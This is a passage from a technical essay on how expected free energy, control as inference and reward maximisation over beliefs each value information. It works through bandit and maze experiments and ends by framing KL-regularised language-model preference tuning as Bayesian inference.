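An agent that maximises reward already accounts for the value of information if it plans over beliefs. It treats its belief as the state, predicts how each observation would change that belief, and works out what it would do next in each case. It doesn't need an added information bonus, which is why Gershman doesn't count information seeking as a distinctive prediction of the free energy principle.

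### Plain conditioning gives the reply no value

Plain conditioning does worse than fixed plans on this problem, in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose the assistant first decides whether to ask and then chooses between A and B, with equal prior probability on each choice. (The earlier example with the two Sams treated "ask, then send to the Sam the user names" as one ready-made option.)

If the assistant doesn't ask, the probability of success for either answer is the average of exp(0) and exp(−4), which is 0.509. If it asks and the user says "A", the assistant knows what the user wants, but the backward message still averages over the assistant's two possible answers. One gives exp(0) and the other exp(−4), so the average is again 0.509. Asking therefore only multiplies the probability of success by exp(−c).

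This doesn't depend on the numbers. For any prior p(u) that is fixed before the reply y arrives,

E over y [ Σᵤ p(u) E[ exp(R) | y, u ] ] = Σᵤ p(u) E[ exp(R) | u ]

because averaging over replies undoes the effect of conditioning on them. The assistant asks 47.5% of the time when the question costs 0.1 and 27% of the time when it costs 1, whether a wrong answer costs 0.5 or 4,000.

Yet the same assistant would use the reply well, answering A 98% of the time after hearing "A". It has no reason to ask because, when it evaluates guessing A, it also conditions on the guess succeeding, and so assigns 98% probability to the user wanting A.

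Holding the dynamics fixed restores the value of the reply. The agent then expects −2 from guessing, while its soft value after a reply is log 0.509, or −0.67, because the entropy-regularised agent still has to choose between its two answers. It asks more often than not when c is below 1.33. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.5, the limit on c is only 0.03, because the agent then picks its answer largely at random even when it knows what the user wants. Lowering the temperature moves the two limits towards 2 and 0.25.

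### How good an approximation the bonus is

Wei asks how far an agent that minimises expected free energy falls short of the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected reward while planning over beliefs. To compare them, Wei writes both as decision problems whose states are beliefs, and the two problems differ in two places.

- In the Bayes-optimal problem, the next belief depends on what the agent observes. Under expected free energy, the agent pushes its belief forward through the dynamics and plans as if no observation would ever revise it. Wei calls this "open-loop" planning.
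- In the Bayes-optimal problem, the reward is only the expected reward. Under expected free energy, it also contains the information gain.

An open-loop planner without the bonus is the agent that never asks. Wei proves that the value it misses by ignoring the next observation lies between zero and

( largest reward / (1 − γ) ) × √( 2 × information gain )

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. So an observation that carries no information has no value, and the more it carries, the more it could be worth. But this is only a ceiling, and its height depends on the size of the rewards. In the example, the information gain stays at 0.69 while the true value of asking goes from 2 to 0.25.

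Wei's main theorem bounds how much total reward each planner loses relative to the Bayes-optimal policy. The bound for expected free energy is the open-loop bound minus a term proportional to the information gain. This supports the claim that the bonus approximates the value of information, but only under three assumptions.

- The preferences are such that an observation gains the agent more expected reward than it loses in future information gain.
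- The agent with the bonus is at least as close to the Bayes-optimal policy, by one measure, as the agent without it.
- Every step offers an information gain of at least 2.

The last assumption is demanding, because a gain of 2 at every step means settling a question with more than seven equally probable answers each time. Wei describes the assumption as conservative and adds that in many practical problems the hidden state becomes clear after a few steps, so all the planners behave alike.

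The theorem compares two upper bounds, so it can't show that the bonus helps in a given problem. In the example where a wrong answer and a question each carry a penalty of 0.5, the bonus makes the agent do worse, since guessing was already optimal. The bonus may also improve the bound only slightly. If γ is 0.9 and no reward is larger than 4, it removes about 3% of the part of the bound that comes from ignoring information. The loss from ignoring observations grows with the square of the planning horizon, while the bonus's correction grows only in proportion to the horizon.

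Wei identifies a further problem with the shape of the bonus. When an agent maximises reward over beliefs, its optimal value is a convex function of the belief, so more certain beliefs are generally worth more. The information gain, by contrast, is concave. A clear reply earns a bonus of 0.69 nats for an agent that is at fifty-fifty and nothing for an agent that already knows the answer. The bonus is therefore largest when the agent is most uncertain, and Wei warns that it can distract the agent from its task.

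### When active inference does maximise reward

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023) asked when active inference agents choose the actions that maximise reward. They made the preference prior proportional to the exponential of the reward times a number β, then let β grow without limit so that the prior put all its weight on the outcomes with the highest reward. They assumed that the agent knows the transition probabilities and infers hidden states exactly.

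Under these conditions the standard scheme, which scores action sequences, maximises reward only when the agent plans one step ahead. Optimal planning works backwards from the last decision to find the best action for each situation the agent might be in, and a list of fixed sequences doesn't specify which action to take in each situation.

A recursive version, "sophisticated inference", does plan this way. It scores each action by its immediate expected free energy plus the expected free energy of the best actions that would follow, given what the agent would then observe. Da Costa and colleagues prove that it maximises reward over any finite horizon, again in the limit of large β. They expect it to "vastly outperform" the standard scheme on most reward-maximising tasks. That is a reasonable inference from the theorem, but the theorem doesn't cover the approximate inference that the practical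 version uses.

The example shows what happens on the way to the limit. With a wrong answer costing 4, and counting only the question's information as before, the agents ask when c is below these values:

| β | Expected free energy, fixed plans | Expected free energy, recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.69 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 2.07 |
| Growing without limit | Never asks, unless the question is free | 2 |

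As β grows, the weight of information relative to reward falls to zero, so the standard agent loses its only reason to ask. The recursive agent becomes the reward maximiser, whose limit of 2 was correct from the start. At β = 1 the recursive agent gives up too much reward to ask, because it counts the reply twice, once for the reward it leads to and once for its information. If a wrong answer reduces reward by 0.5, the agent will give up as much as 0.94 to ask, nearly four times what the reply is worth.

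Wei draws the same conclusion about the recursive version, and adds that raising β reduces the distraction. This works for the recursive agent at every stake, but for an agent with fixed plans, neither raising nor lowering β is always safe. To ask exactly when asking is worthwhile, that agent needs a β of about 0.35 when the penalty for a wrong answer is 4 and about 2.8 when it is 0.5, so whoever sets β must already know the value of the information.

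Da Costa and colleagues also find that information still matters in the limit, but only as a tie-breaker. If several plans tie for the highest expected reward, the agent picks the one that keeps future states most varied and makes observations most informative about them. In the example, it would ask a question before giving its fixed answer if asking didn't reduce its reward.

At the other extreme, the score can reduce to information gain alone. Gershman gives two conditions for this in an agent with no separate preferences, exact inference and a plan that fully determines the observations. But an agent learns nothing from an observation it can predict with certainty, so when the conditions hold, the information gain and the score are both zero. The reduction is more useful for an agent with flat preferences, which ranks plans by expected information gain, as an experimenter with no stake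 in the result should.

### When the agent doesn't know how the world works

So far the agent has known the rules and lacked one fact. In reinforcement learning it usually has to learn the rules too, such as the reward for each action. This is formally the same problem, with the unknown rules as a hidden state that never changes, and the agent can learn about them by trying untested actions. But control as inference, as commonly applied to learning, uses only the agent's best estimates of the rewards and ignores how uncertain those estimates are.

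*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) illustrates the result with a problem in which the reward of one action is unknown. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 either always gives 2 or always gives −2, and the agent considers these equally probable. The remaining actions give slightly less than 1. The agent chooses an action many times.

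If more than three plays remain, including the trial, the best policy is to try action 2 once, then keep choosing it if it pays 2 and switch to action 1 for good if it pays −2. The trial lowers the expected reward of that play by 1, but with probability one half it raises the reward of every later play by 1.

Now suppose there are 100 actions, and the agent chooses each with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. Action 2 has an expected reward of 0, so the agent tries it 0.37% of the time and takes about 270 plays on average to learn its actual reward. It spends nearly 99% of its plays on the 98 actions it knows can't be the best. A lower temperature makes the agent greedier and the wait longer. At 0.1, it tries action 2 about once in two million plays.

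O'Donoghue and colleagues trace this to the optimality variable. Its "posterior" has no general relation to the probability that an action is the best one, although it looks like that probability. The agent believes action 2 has a 50% chance of being the best, but control as inference assigns it a probability of 0.37%.

An information bonus of fixed size doesn't solve this problem. One trial of action 2 gives 0.69 nats of information and lowers the expected reward by 1, so an agent that picks the fixed plan with the lowest G chooses action 1. It makes the same choice whether 10 or 10 million plays remain, although the information is worth about a million times more in the second case.

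#### K-learning

K-learning, the repair that O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend, averages the exponential of an action's value over the agent's beliefs, instead of taking the exponential of the average value. At a temperature of 1, this raises the weight of action 2 in the problem above from 1 to (e² + e⁻²)/2, or 3.76, and the agent tries it 1.4% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent tries it 99% of the time.

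This is the same average exponential that led the agent to accept the lottery under plain conditioning. An agent that is optimistic about a coin flip repeats the mistake on every play, but here the optimism is about a fixed fact and ends when the agent learns that fact, so it leads to at most one bad play.

For problems with many steps, K-learning changes the temperature on a schedule and adds a bonus to each estimated reward. The bonus is inversely proportional to the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. O'Donoghue and colleagues measure the methods by regret, the shortfall from what an agent that knew the rules would have earned. The expected regret on the one-unknown-action problem is as follows.

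| Method | Expected regret |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal policy | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| K-learning | At most 2.2 |
| Control as inference | Grows with the number of actions, even at its best temperature |

Thompson sampling is an old method in which the agent draws one possible world from its beliefs and acts as if that world were true until the episode ends.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested the methods on DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent starts at the top left and drops one row at each step, moving left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the agent reaches the only prize, at the bottom right, by moving right every time. An agent that explores by acting randomly needs roughly twice as many attempts for each extra row. Thompson sampling and K-learning scaled well to large grids and control as inference did not, both with tables and with small neural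 networks. They acknowledge that control-as-inference algorithms do extremely well where exploration isn't the main difficulty, which helps explain why the weakness went unnoticed.

#### Questions that take many steps to ask

In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023), an agent moves along a chain of states. At each state it can continue, for a tiny negative reward, or leave, for a reward of zero. The last state gives a reward of either +1 or −1, which is the same every time, and the agent considers the two values equally likely.

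Control as inference moves on about half the time at each state, so the number of episodes it needs to reach the end grows exponentially with the length of the chain. An agent with correct probabilities can do just as badly. Moving on has a 50% probability of being the best action at every state, so an agent that draws its action from that probability afresh at each state will also leave about half the time. But taking a few steps and then leaving is never the best plan, whatever the reward at the last state. Once it has moved on, the agent should act as if that reward is +1, because moving on is only right in that case.

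So Tarbouriech and colleagues work with the probability that the optimal policy would visit a given state and take a given action there. Conditioning each choice on the earlier ones having been optimal gets the agent to the end in two episodes on average, as does Thompson sampling. The exact probability is usually too expensive to compute, so they approximate it by solving a convex optimisation problem, a method they call VAPOR. It maximises

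Σ λ × ( expected reward + σ √(−2 log λ) )

where the sum runs over states and actions, λ is the probability of visiting each pair, and σ measures the agent's uncertainty about its reward. VAPOR reaches the end of the chain in the first episode. When the agent has learned the rewards, σ is close to zero and only the expected reward remains.

Expected free energy also does well on this problem. Reaching the end gives 0.69 nats of information, so the plan to walk there has the lowest G if the total penalty for walking is below 0.69. The bonus makes the agent commit to a long sequence of steps, which random exploration can't make it do.

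On DeepSea, VAPOR learned faster than K-learning and Thompson sampling as the grid grew. Tarbouriech and colleagues also built a simplified version for neural networks and ran it on 57 Atari games. It reached a comparable agent's peak median score in about half as many frames as that agent, and in about two thirds as many as the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus. These games are much closer to practical use than the chain, but the simplified version drops part of the original objective.

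#### A bonus measured in reward

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, repair the inference model itself, by adding an "uncertainty" variable beside the optimality variable. With U as the probability that this variable is "yes", the agent's reward becomes

(1 − U) × estimated reward + U × uncertainty

Most methods add a bonus to the estimated reward. Ma and Lee instead replace the estimate, because an unfamiliar action's estimated reward is unreliable and can mislead the agent. They prove that, over a long enough run, their method's regret is close to the lowest any algorithm can achieve.

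K-learning, VAPOR and EUBRL all seek information, and all tie the size of the bonus to the rewards. In VAPOR, σ is in units of reward. The guarantee for EUBRL uses a scaling factor that grows with the largest possible reward. The information bonus in expected free energy doesn't depend on the stake, which is why its limit in the ask-or-guess example didn't change.

### The case for an intrinsic drive

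Advocates of active inference have two good arguments for keeping the bonus, even though a perfect reward maximiser wouldn't need it.

One is that perfect reward maximisation usually takes too much computation. The earlier example, with four actions and ten steps, had about a million fixed plans. If each action can lead to five different observations, a planner over beliefs must consider about ten trillion sequences of actions and observations. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe exact planning as intractable for all but the simplest problems, and warn that approximations can fail badly with too little computation. A common shortcut, QMDP, assumes that the hidden state will become visible after the next step. Wei notes that an agent using it therefore takes no actions to gather information.

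A bonus lets a short-horizon planner act as though it had looked further ahead. Cooper and Velasquez (2026) provide evidence for this in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*. A ρ-POMDP is a partially observed problem whose reward can depend on the agent's beliefs. They show that minimising expected free energy is equivalent to solving a ρ-POMDP in which information gain has a weight of exactly 1. In their tests, the bonus matched or outperformed reward-only planning at the same horizon and avoided the excessive exploration seen with bonuses tuned to each task. The tests ranged from the classic Tiger problem, in which the agent can listen before opening one of two doors, to an inspection task with more than 65,000 states.

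It matters that the comparison is at the same horizon. A reward maximiser that looks one step ahead in the ask-or-guess example counts the penalty for asking but not the better answer that follows, so almost any information bonus would improve it. The result shows that the bonus is a good substitute for planning depth, but not that an agent should seek more information than deeper planning would justify.

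Cooper and Velasquez argue that the weight needs no tuning because reward and information are in the same units. But the preference prior converts reward into those units, and the designer chooses the prior's scale. Da Costa and colleagues, who also contrast active inference with the "ad-hoc" bonuses of reinforcement learning, say that changing the preferences can adjust the balance between exploring and exploiting. This is a form of tuning, though a default that works across several tasks is still useful.

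The argument from tractability applies only to the version of expected free energy that takes little compute. Nuijten and colleagues describe recursive methods that search a tree of future beliefs or use dynamic programming. These methods perform much of the computation that a reward maximiser over beliefs would need, so the information bonus has little left to compensate for.

The other argument concerns learning without a set task. The value of information depends on a decision the agent expects to make, but a child playing with blocks or a scientist with an odd result may not know how they will use what they learn. An agent with no rewards in its model has no reason to learn anything unless curiosity is part of its objective.

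*Active inference and artificial reasoning* tests this question with a simulated agent that has to discover a hidden rule. The agent identified the rule when it had every information term. Without the information gain about which model is correct, it still had two plausible hypotheses after 32 trials. Without the information gain about parameters as well, it did worse and finished with the two equally plausible. The terms matter for an agent that chooses its observations this way. But the comparison leaves out a reward maximiser that plans over beliefs and is rewarded for naming the right rule. That agent would also have had a reason to tell the hypotheses apart.

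Da Costa and colleagues add that people in experiments don't simply maximise reward, but explore deliberately and keep their options open. But as the paper acknowledges, exploring usually leads to more reward in the long run, so a far-sighted reward maximiser would behave the same way.

Much of the case for curiosity can be restated as a claim about later tasks that the designer left out. Suppose a wrong answer lowers reward by 0.5, the user's preference for A or B will matter again in later tasks, and asking is the only way to learn it. Each task adds 0.25 to the value of the reply, so over three tasks the reply is worth 0.75, and an agent willing to give up as much as 0.69 for it is about right. The same limit is too high for one task, when the reply is worth only 0.25, and far too low for thirty, when it is worth 7.5.

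## Telling the objectives apart in simulated tasks

In a simulated task, the experimenter sets the rewards and probabilities, so they can work out what each objective recommends and compare that with what the agent does. If an agent takes a detour to read a cue and ends up with less reward than the direct route would have given, it values information for its own sake. If it chooses a bad gamble over a safe option, it is probably planning as if uncertain outcomes will turn out in its favor. If it passes up a good option because the best next action depends on which state it reaches, it is probably comparing fixed plans.

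A cue visit on its own is weak evidence, because a far-sighted reward maximiser will also make a detour that is worth it.

### A cue that costs nothing

Nuijten and colleagues tested their epistemic priors in a T-maze with a reward in one arm and a cue that shows which arm. The maze is like that of van Oostrum and colleagues, except that the agent can move only between neighbouring locations. The agent plans four steps ahead, takes the most probable action, and plans again. Each method ran for 200 episodes.

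| Agent | Found the reward | Visited the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Plain conditioning | 48% | 0% |
| Planning correction only | 52% | 0% |
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% |
| Expected free energy, fixed plans | 100% | 100% |
| Sophisticated inference (recursive) | 100% | 100% |

They conclude that the epistemic priors are "necessary and sufficient" for this kind of information gathering. "Sufficient" is fair, but "necessary" is too strong, because an agent that cared only about reward and planned over its future beliefs would visit the cue too. The agent's preferences depend only on its final location, and the correct arm is worth 2 more than the wrong one. Relative to the wrong arm, the expected reward is 1 for going straight to an arm and 2 for reading the cue first. The detour fits within the four steps and doesn't reduce the reward.

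Neither of the agents that ignored the cue plans that way. The planning-corrected agent has a policy, but the policy picks an action based only on the agent's location, which doesn't include the side the reward is on. Its plan for the junction is therefore the same whatever the cue shows, and it can't foresee using that information.

One of the two agents always walks to the left arm and the other always walks to the right, so their scores of 48% and 52% add up to 100% and don't measure skill. In a separate check with 20 episodes, the scores were 75% and 25%. Nuijten and colleagues attribute the 25% to the corrected planner's lack of goal-directed priors, but its objective contains the same preference prior as the others. More likely, the reward happened to be on one side in 15 of the 20 episodes.

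The same checks show how an information-seeking objective can fail to produce information-seeking behaviour. The free energy of the agent with epistemic priors looked flat after about 500 rounds of optimisation, but the agent needed about 1,500 to succeed every time. Over that period, the probability that it began by heading for the cue rose from 0.05 to 0.41. Anyone who stopped optimising when the curve flattened would have concluded that the agent did not seek the cue.

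### Why plain conditioning played safe

The T-maze has no random transitions, so it can't separate plans from policies. Nuijten and colleagues adapted the knob task of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues to do that. The agent jumps among five locations, and a hidden variable determines which of two of them is the goal. With the knob at its top setting of 4, every jump lands where the agent aims. At lower settings, the agent may fall into a safe spot that it can't leave. With the knob at 4, the agent earns 1 for finishing on the goal and loses 1 for finishing on any of the other four locations. The safe spot earns it 0.33. A cue reveals the goal and then moves the agent to a random location.

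| Agent | Mean reward | Reached goal | Ended in safe spot | Visited the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conditioning | 0.33 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Planning correction only | 0.18 | 17% | 64% | 0% |
| Expected free energy, fixed plans | 0.56 | 61% | 21% | 66% |
| Sophisticated inference | 0.96 | 94% | 6% | 100% |
| Epistemic priors | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The agent that scored fixed plans with expected free energy skipped the cue a third of the time. After the cue, the jump that reaches the goal depends on where the agent lands, so no fixed plan that goes through the cue reliably reaches the goal.

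The agent using plain conditioning chose the safe option in all 200 episodes. This is surprising because the earlier lottery suggests that an optimistic agent would guess between the two possible goals, even though a blind guess averages 0 and the safe option gives 0.33.

One reason is that the stakes are small. Plain conditioning gives the guess a weight of (e¹ + e⁻¹)/2, or 1.54, and the safe spot a weight of e^0.33, or 1.39. An agent choosing between the two by these weights would guess only 53% of the time.

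The other reason is that plain conditioning scores an action by averaging over everything the agent might do afterwards, including its mistakes. Most later moves from an ordinary location end badly, while no later move from the safe spot can do any harm. We can work through the backward pass from the published rules if we assume that the knob starts at 4 and that finishing on the cue earns nothing. Turning the knob down then has a probability of about 15% as the first move, and no other move has more than 13%. These probabilities are close, but the agent always carries out its most probable action, so it turns the knob down first every time.

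If all the rewards were three times as large, the same calculation would keep the knob up and send the agent to one of the two possible goals, where it would be right half the time. So plain conditioning is still optimistic in the maze, but too weakly to matter at the original reward sizes.

The corrected planner's row is harder to interpret because it may reflect the optimiser as much as the objective. This planner leaves the beliefs about chance free, and by the same calculation its objective favours the guess (0.43, against 0.13 for trying to reach the safe spot within its three-step horizon). Yet it ended in the safe spot 64% of the time, and in other runs its success rate reached 40% at some learning rates.

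### When a task doesn't need the information term

DoorKey is a standard reinforcement learning task in which an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. Nuijten and colleagues made it harder by letting the agent see only the 3×3 patch of cells around it. Over 100 episodes, plain conditioning succeeded 4% of the time. The planning correction alone raised this to 89%. The agent with epistemic priors also reached 89%, but took more steps on average (30.7 against 27.3).

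The information term wasn't needed because the key and the door come into view as the agent walks around. Nuijten and colleagues also conclude that the planning correction is necessary here, but their agent with epistemic priors did just as well, and the objective they give for it doesn't include the correction. Either the correction or the epistemic priors was enough to make plain conditioning work. No run combined the two, so the experiment can't show what the information term adds to the correction. It does show that success rates alone may not distinguish the objectives.

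### Scanning ice and checking rocks

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues did combine them. They ran 1,000 episodes in each of three small grid worlds.

- In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses slippery ice with two hidden holes. It can spend a step on a scan that makes its sensors almost exact for the rest of the episode.
- In RockSample, three rocks at known positions are each good or bad with equal probability. A good rock earns 2, a bad one loses 3, and leaving the grid earns 1. A check takes one step and gives a single reading of one rock, which is more reliable from close by.
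- In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among pits and a monster, using faint signals from neighbouring cells. A scan sharpens the signals for one step.

| Agent | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, mean reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conditioning | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and risk term | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
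| Full expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The information terms account for most of the difference here. In RockSample, every agent without them walked straight to the exit in three steps, while the full agent collected 98.7% of the good rocks.

But RockSample also shows most clearly why this isn't a contest between curiosity and reward. On average 1.5 of the three rocks are good, so the most any agent can expect is 1.5 × 2 + 1 = 4. The full agent reached that ceiling, with a little luck in the draw. A perfect reward maximiser would do at least as well, and it would have to check rocks to do so, because sampling an unchecked rock loses 0.5 on average.

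The reward-driven agents didn't check because their planning method holds the belief about the rocks fixed and updates it only when a real reading arrives. Since a check never changes the belief during planning, it has no value in the plan unless the objective includes a term that rewards checking directly.

The 24.0% in Wumpus World is not evidence of information seeking either. The risk term favours unpredictable outcomes. With a 1% chance of slipping, this bonus is about 0.07 per move, which may be just enough to keep the agent from stalling near the start, as the two simpler agents did. The optimisation for this agent also converged in at most 40% of the test runs there.

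### Preferences can hide the information term

Kouw compared a standard expected free energy planner, the agent with an information constraint, and QMDP, which plans as if the hidden state will become known. Each task ran for 200 trials.

In a T-maze, both information-seeking agents visited the cue and found the reward every time. QMDP found the reward in 82% of trials, and it visited the cue in 79% of them even though it assigns no value to what the cue reveals. An agent that expects to learn the answer anyway has no reason to avoid the cue, so a cue visit that causes no delay is weak evidence of the agent's objective.

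The second task put the cue at the end of a dead-end corridor, several steps away from both possible goals.

| Agent | Visited the cue | Reached the right goal |
|---|---|---|
| QMDP | 1% | 37% |
| Expected free energy | 0% | 45% |
| Expected free energy, loss-averse preferences | 100% | Nearly 100% (199 of 200) |
| Information constraint | 100% | 84% |

The two middle rows have the same objective and differ only in their preferences. The first version gave "nothing yet" and "loss" a preferred probability of 0.1% each, and the reward 99.8%. A wrong guess was therefore no worse than waiting, and every step without the reward lowered the score by about 6.9. Information from the cue could add at most 0.69, so the agent went straight to the nearest goal and guessed. When the preferences made a loss worse than waiting, the agent went to the cue every time.

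An observer who saw only the first version would have wrongly ruled out an information term. The second version doesn't prove that there is one, because a reward maximiser with the same dislike of losses would also have had good reason to read the cue first.

The third task comes closest to separating the two objectives. The agent stands at a junction with time for only one branch. One branch has a cue that shows which goal has the reward. The other has a gate, and the agent doesn't know where it leads. What the agent learns about the gate carries over to later trials.

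The agent with the information constraint tried the gate in each of the first 29 trials and guessed the goal, getting it right 34% of the time. Once it had little left to learn about the gate, it went to the cue in every trial and was always right. The standard planner with an added novelty term made the same switch after trial 15. A third agent, which knew from the start where the gate led, went straight to the cue and was always right.

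Curiosity reduced the reward in that comparison. The cue alone was enough for a perfect score, so learning about the gate couldn't improve it. The constrained agent gave up the reward in 19 of the 200 trials and the standard planner in 9. An agent that valued information only as a means to reward would have had no reason to try the gate. Kouw's reward-driven baseline, QMDP, is not such an agent, because it ignored the information in both branches, and it scored 49%.

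### How reward-only planners handle the rocks

None of these experiments includes an agent that maximises reward while planning over its own future beliefs, although RockSample was invented to test one. Smith and Simmons (2004) introduced the task in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* for a planner whose objective is long-term reward, with no term for information. The planner keeps upper and lower limits on the value of each belief and narrows them by searching forward from the agent's starting belief. In their version, a good rock earns 10, a bad one loses 10, and the exit earns 10. Checking a rock earns nothing, but *DESPOT* (2016), which describes a later planner, points out that an agent has to check rocks to get a high total.

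An agent that never checks can't average more than 10 in this version, because a blind sample is worth 0 and the exit is worth 10. In *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), a reward-only planner with about a second to plan each move averaged 18.43 or 21.36 on a 7×7 grid with eight rocks, depending on the rough policy it started from. It must have checked to score that high, even though its objective doesn't reward information.

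Cooper and Velasquez compared expected free energy with a reward-only planner that used the same search. With eight rocks on a 7×7 grid, the bonus in expected free energy raised the reward from 11.75 to 19.57. With 11 rocks on an 11×11 grid, the two agents tied at 13.64. However, 19.57 is within the range that the older planner reached without a bonus. The comparison is rough because rock positions and discounting may differ between the two studies, but it suggests that the bonus made up for a shallow search.

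Some results in this literature are weak evidence about the objective because programmers hand-coded the curiosity. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) used a rule that steers its simulations towards checking rocks with conflicting readings. Reward-only planners have had similar help. POMCP, which *DESPOT* used for comparison, simulates the future with a rule that samples a rock only if most of its readings were good.

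### Reading an unknown agent

The 2026 mazes are small, and the agents know exactly how their environments work, apart from the gate and the hidden layouts. The RockSample grid had eight possible combinations of good and bad rocks. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) tested planners on a version with 20 rocks, which has more than a million combinations. It is unclear whether the objectives would differ in the same way at that scale.

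A more basic limit is that the experimenters gave each agent its objective and then observed its behaviour. Inferring an unknown objective from behaviour is harder, since an agent can visit a cue out of curiosity, good planning or, as with QMDP, indifference. The most useful experiments would vary one thing at a time, such as the penalty for asking or how much the answer matters, which none of the maze studies did systematically.

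In the table, a "corrected planning" agent holds the true odds fixed but can't foresee using an answer, and a "reward maximiser" plans over its future beliefs.

| Test | Plain conditioning | Corrected planning | Reward maximiser | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free cue that would settle the decision | Indifferent | Indifferent | Visits | Visits, unless its preferences punish delay |
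| A cue that lowers reward by more than it is worth | Usually skips | Usually skips | Skips | Visits if the information gain outweighs the loss |
| Something to learn that can't raise reward | No interest | No interest | No interest | Investigates until little is left to learn |
| The same question with higher stakes | No change | No change | Gives up more for the answer | No change with fixed plans; gives up more with recursive planning |
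| A bad gamble against a safe option | Gambles if the possible win is large relative to the temperature | Usually declines | Declines | Usually declines, with a small bonus for uncertain outcomes |
| The right move depends on a random result | Depends on the size of the rewards | Adapts | Adapts | Avoids the situation with fixed plans; adapts with recursive planning |

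## Writing a preference-tuned language model in both forms

Developers who tune a language model to human preferences specify the objective it should maximise, as the experimenters did for the agents in the mazes. For a single reply, that objective is exactly the control-as-inference objective. In longer conversations, some training methods reintroduce the optimism bias, and the standard objective has no term for gaining information.

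### Tuning as a posterior

Developers fit a reward model r(u) to human comparisons of replies, then train a tuned model π to maximise

J(π) = E_π[ r(u) ] − β D(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the base model, and β sets how much reward the tuned model must gain to offset moving away from it. This β divides the reward, as the temperature α did earlier, whereas the β of Da Costa and colleagues multiplied it.

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, finds the best π in four steps.

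1. Write J as a sum over replies and add λ(1 − Σ π(u)), which keeps the probabilities adding up to one.
2. Differentiate with respect to π(u) and set the result to zero: r(u) − β( log(π(u)/π₀(u)) + 1 ) − λ = 0.
3. Solve for π(u), which equals π₀(u) exp(r(u)/β) times a factor that is the same for every reply.
4. Choose that factor so that the probabilities sum to one.

The result is

π\*(u) = π₀(u) exp(r(u)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(u) exp(r(u)/β)

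J is strictly concave, so no other distribution does as well. Suppose the base model gives one of three replies to a question:

| Reply | Base model | Reward | Tuned, β = 4 | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 20% | 0 | 29% | 51% | 96% |
| Right but curt | 50% | −1 | 56% | 47% | 4% |
| Wrong | 30% | −4 | 16% | 1% | Almost never |

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, reach the same formula with an optimality variable. If no reward is above zero, we can let the probability of "yes" for reply u be exp(r(u)/β). Bayes' rule then gives

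p(u | yes) = π₀(u) exp(r(u)/β) / p(yes)

This is π\*, with Z as the overall probability of "yes". The base model is the prior, and the assumption that the reply is a good one is the evidence. Substituting π\* into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β D(π ‖ π\*)

so raising J is the same as bringing the tuned model closer to the posterior. This is the identity that explained the lottery, except that the only probabilities that can change are now the model's own.

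Korbak and colleagues use the result to explain why the KL penalty is there. Without it, the best model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring reply, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also argue that the method succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. Their evidence is that maximising reward alone makes a model's text repetitive. They also point to a method that minimises the divergence in the other direction, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning but works about as well as the KL-penalised method.

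Real training only approximates π\*. Fan notes that the common algorithms optimise substitutes for J. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance, and that the limiting result is only suggestive of what happens in practice. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training.

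*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes how direct preference methods solve the formula for the reward, r(u) = β log(π\*(u)/π₀(u)) + β log Z, so that developers can train on comparisons without a separate reward model. But any tuned model that gives nonzero probability to the same replies as its base model has an implied reward of this kind. If a tuned model asks more questions than its base model, the rearranged formula will always represent this as a reward for asking.

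### One reply leaves nothing to chance

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) treats this as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) adds that if later steps count as much as earlier ones, the penalties summed over the steps equal one penalty on the whole sequence. So we can write the same objective over tokens or over whole replies.

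The backward pass from the earlier section then gives the value of a half-written reply s as

V(s) = β log E[ exp(r/β) ]

where the average runs over the ways the base model might finish it. *PITA* (2025) notes that the values take a simple form like this only when the transitions are deterministic. It is the same average exponential that made the lottery look attractive, but here it is correct.

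Suppose the model can open with a joke or with a plain sentence, and the base model does each half the time. A plain opening always gets a reward of −1. Half of the base model's jokes work and score 0, and the other half offend and score −10. These numbers are the same as the lottery's, so the tuned model opens with a joke 58% of the time. But the tuned model also chooses which joke to write, and only about one in 22,000 of its jokes is offensive. Its average reward is therefore −0.42. The lottery player expected the same average but got −3.30.

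Plain conditioning and Levine's correction therefore give the same tuned model for one reply to a fixed prompt. Russo makes a similar point about imitating successful runs. In general, such runs contain lucky events as well as good actions, and a model that imitates the actions "cannot re-create the luck", but text generation has no such events.

### Where chance comes back

That argument holds only if the model writes everything that affects the outcome and the reward is a fixed function of what it writes.

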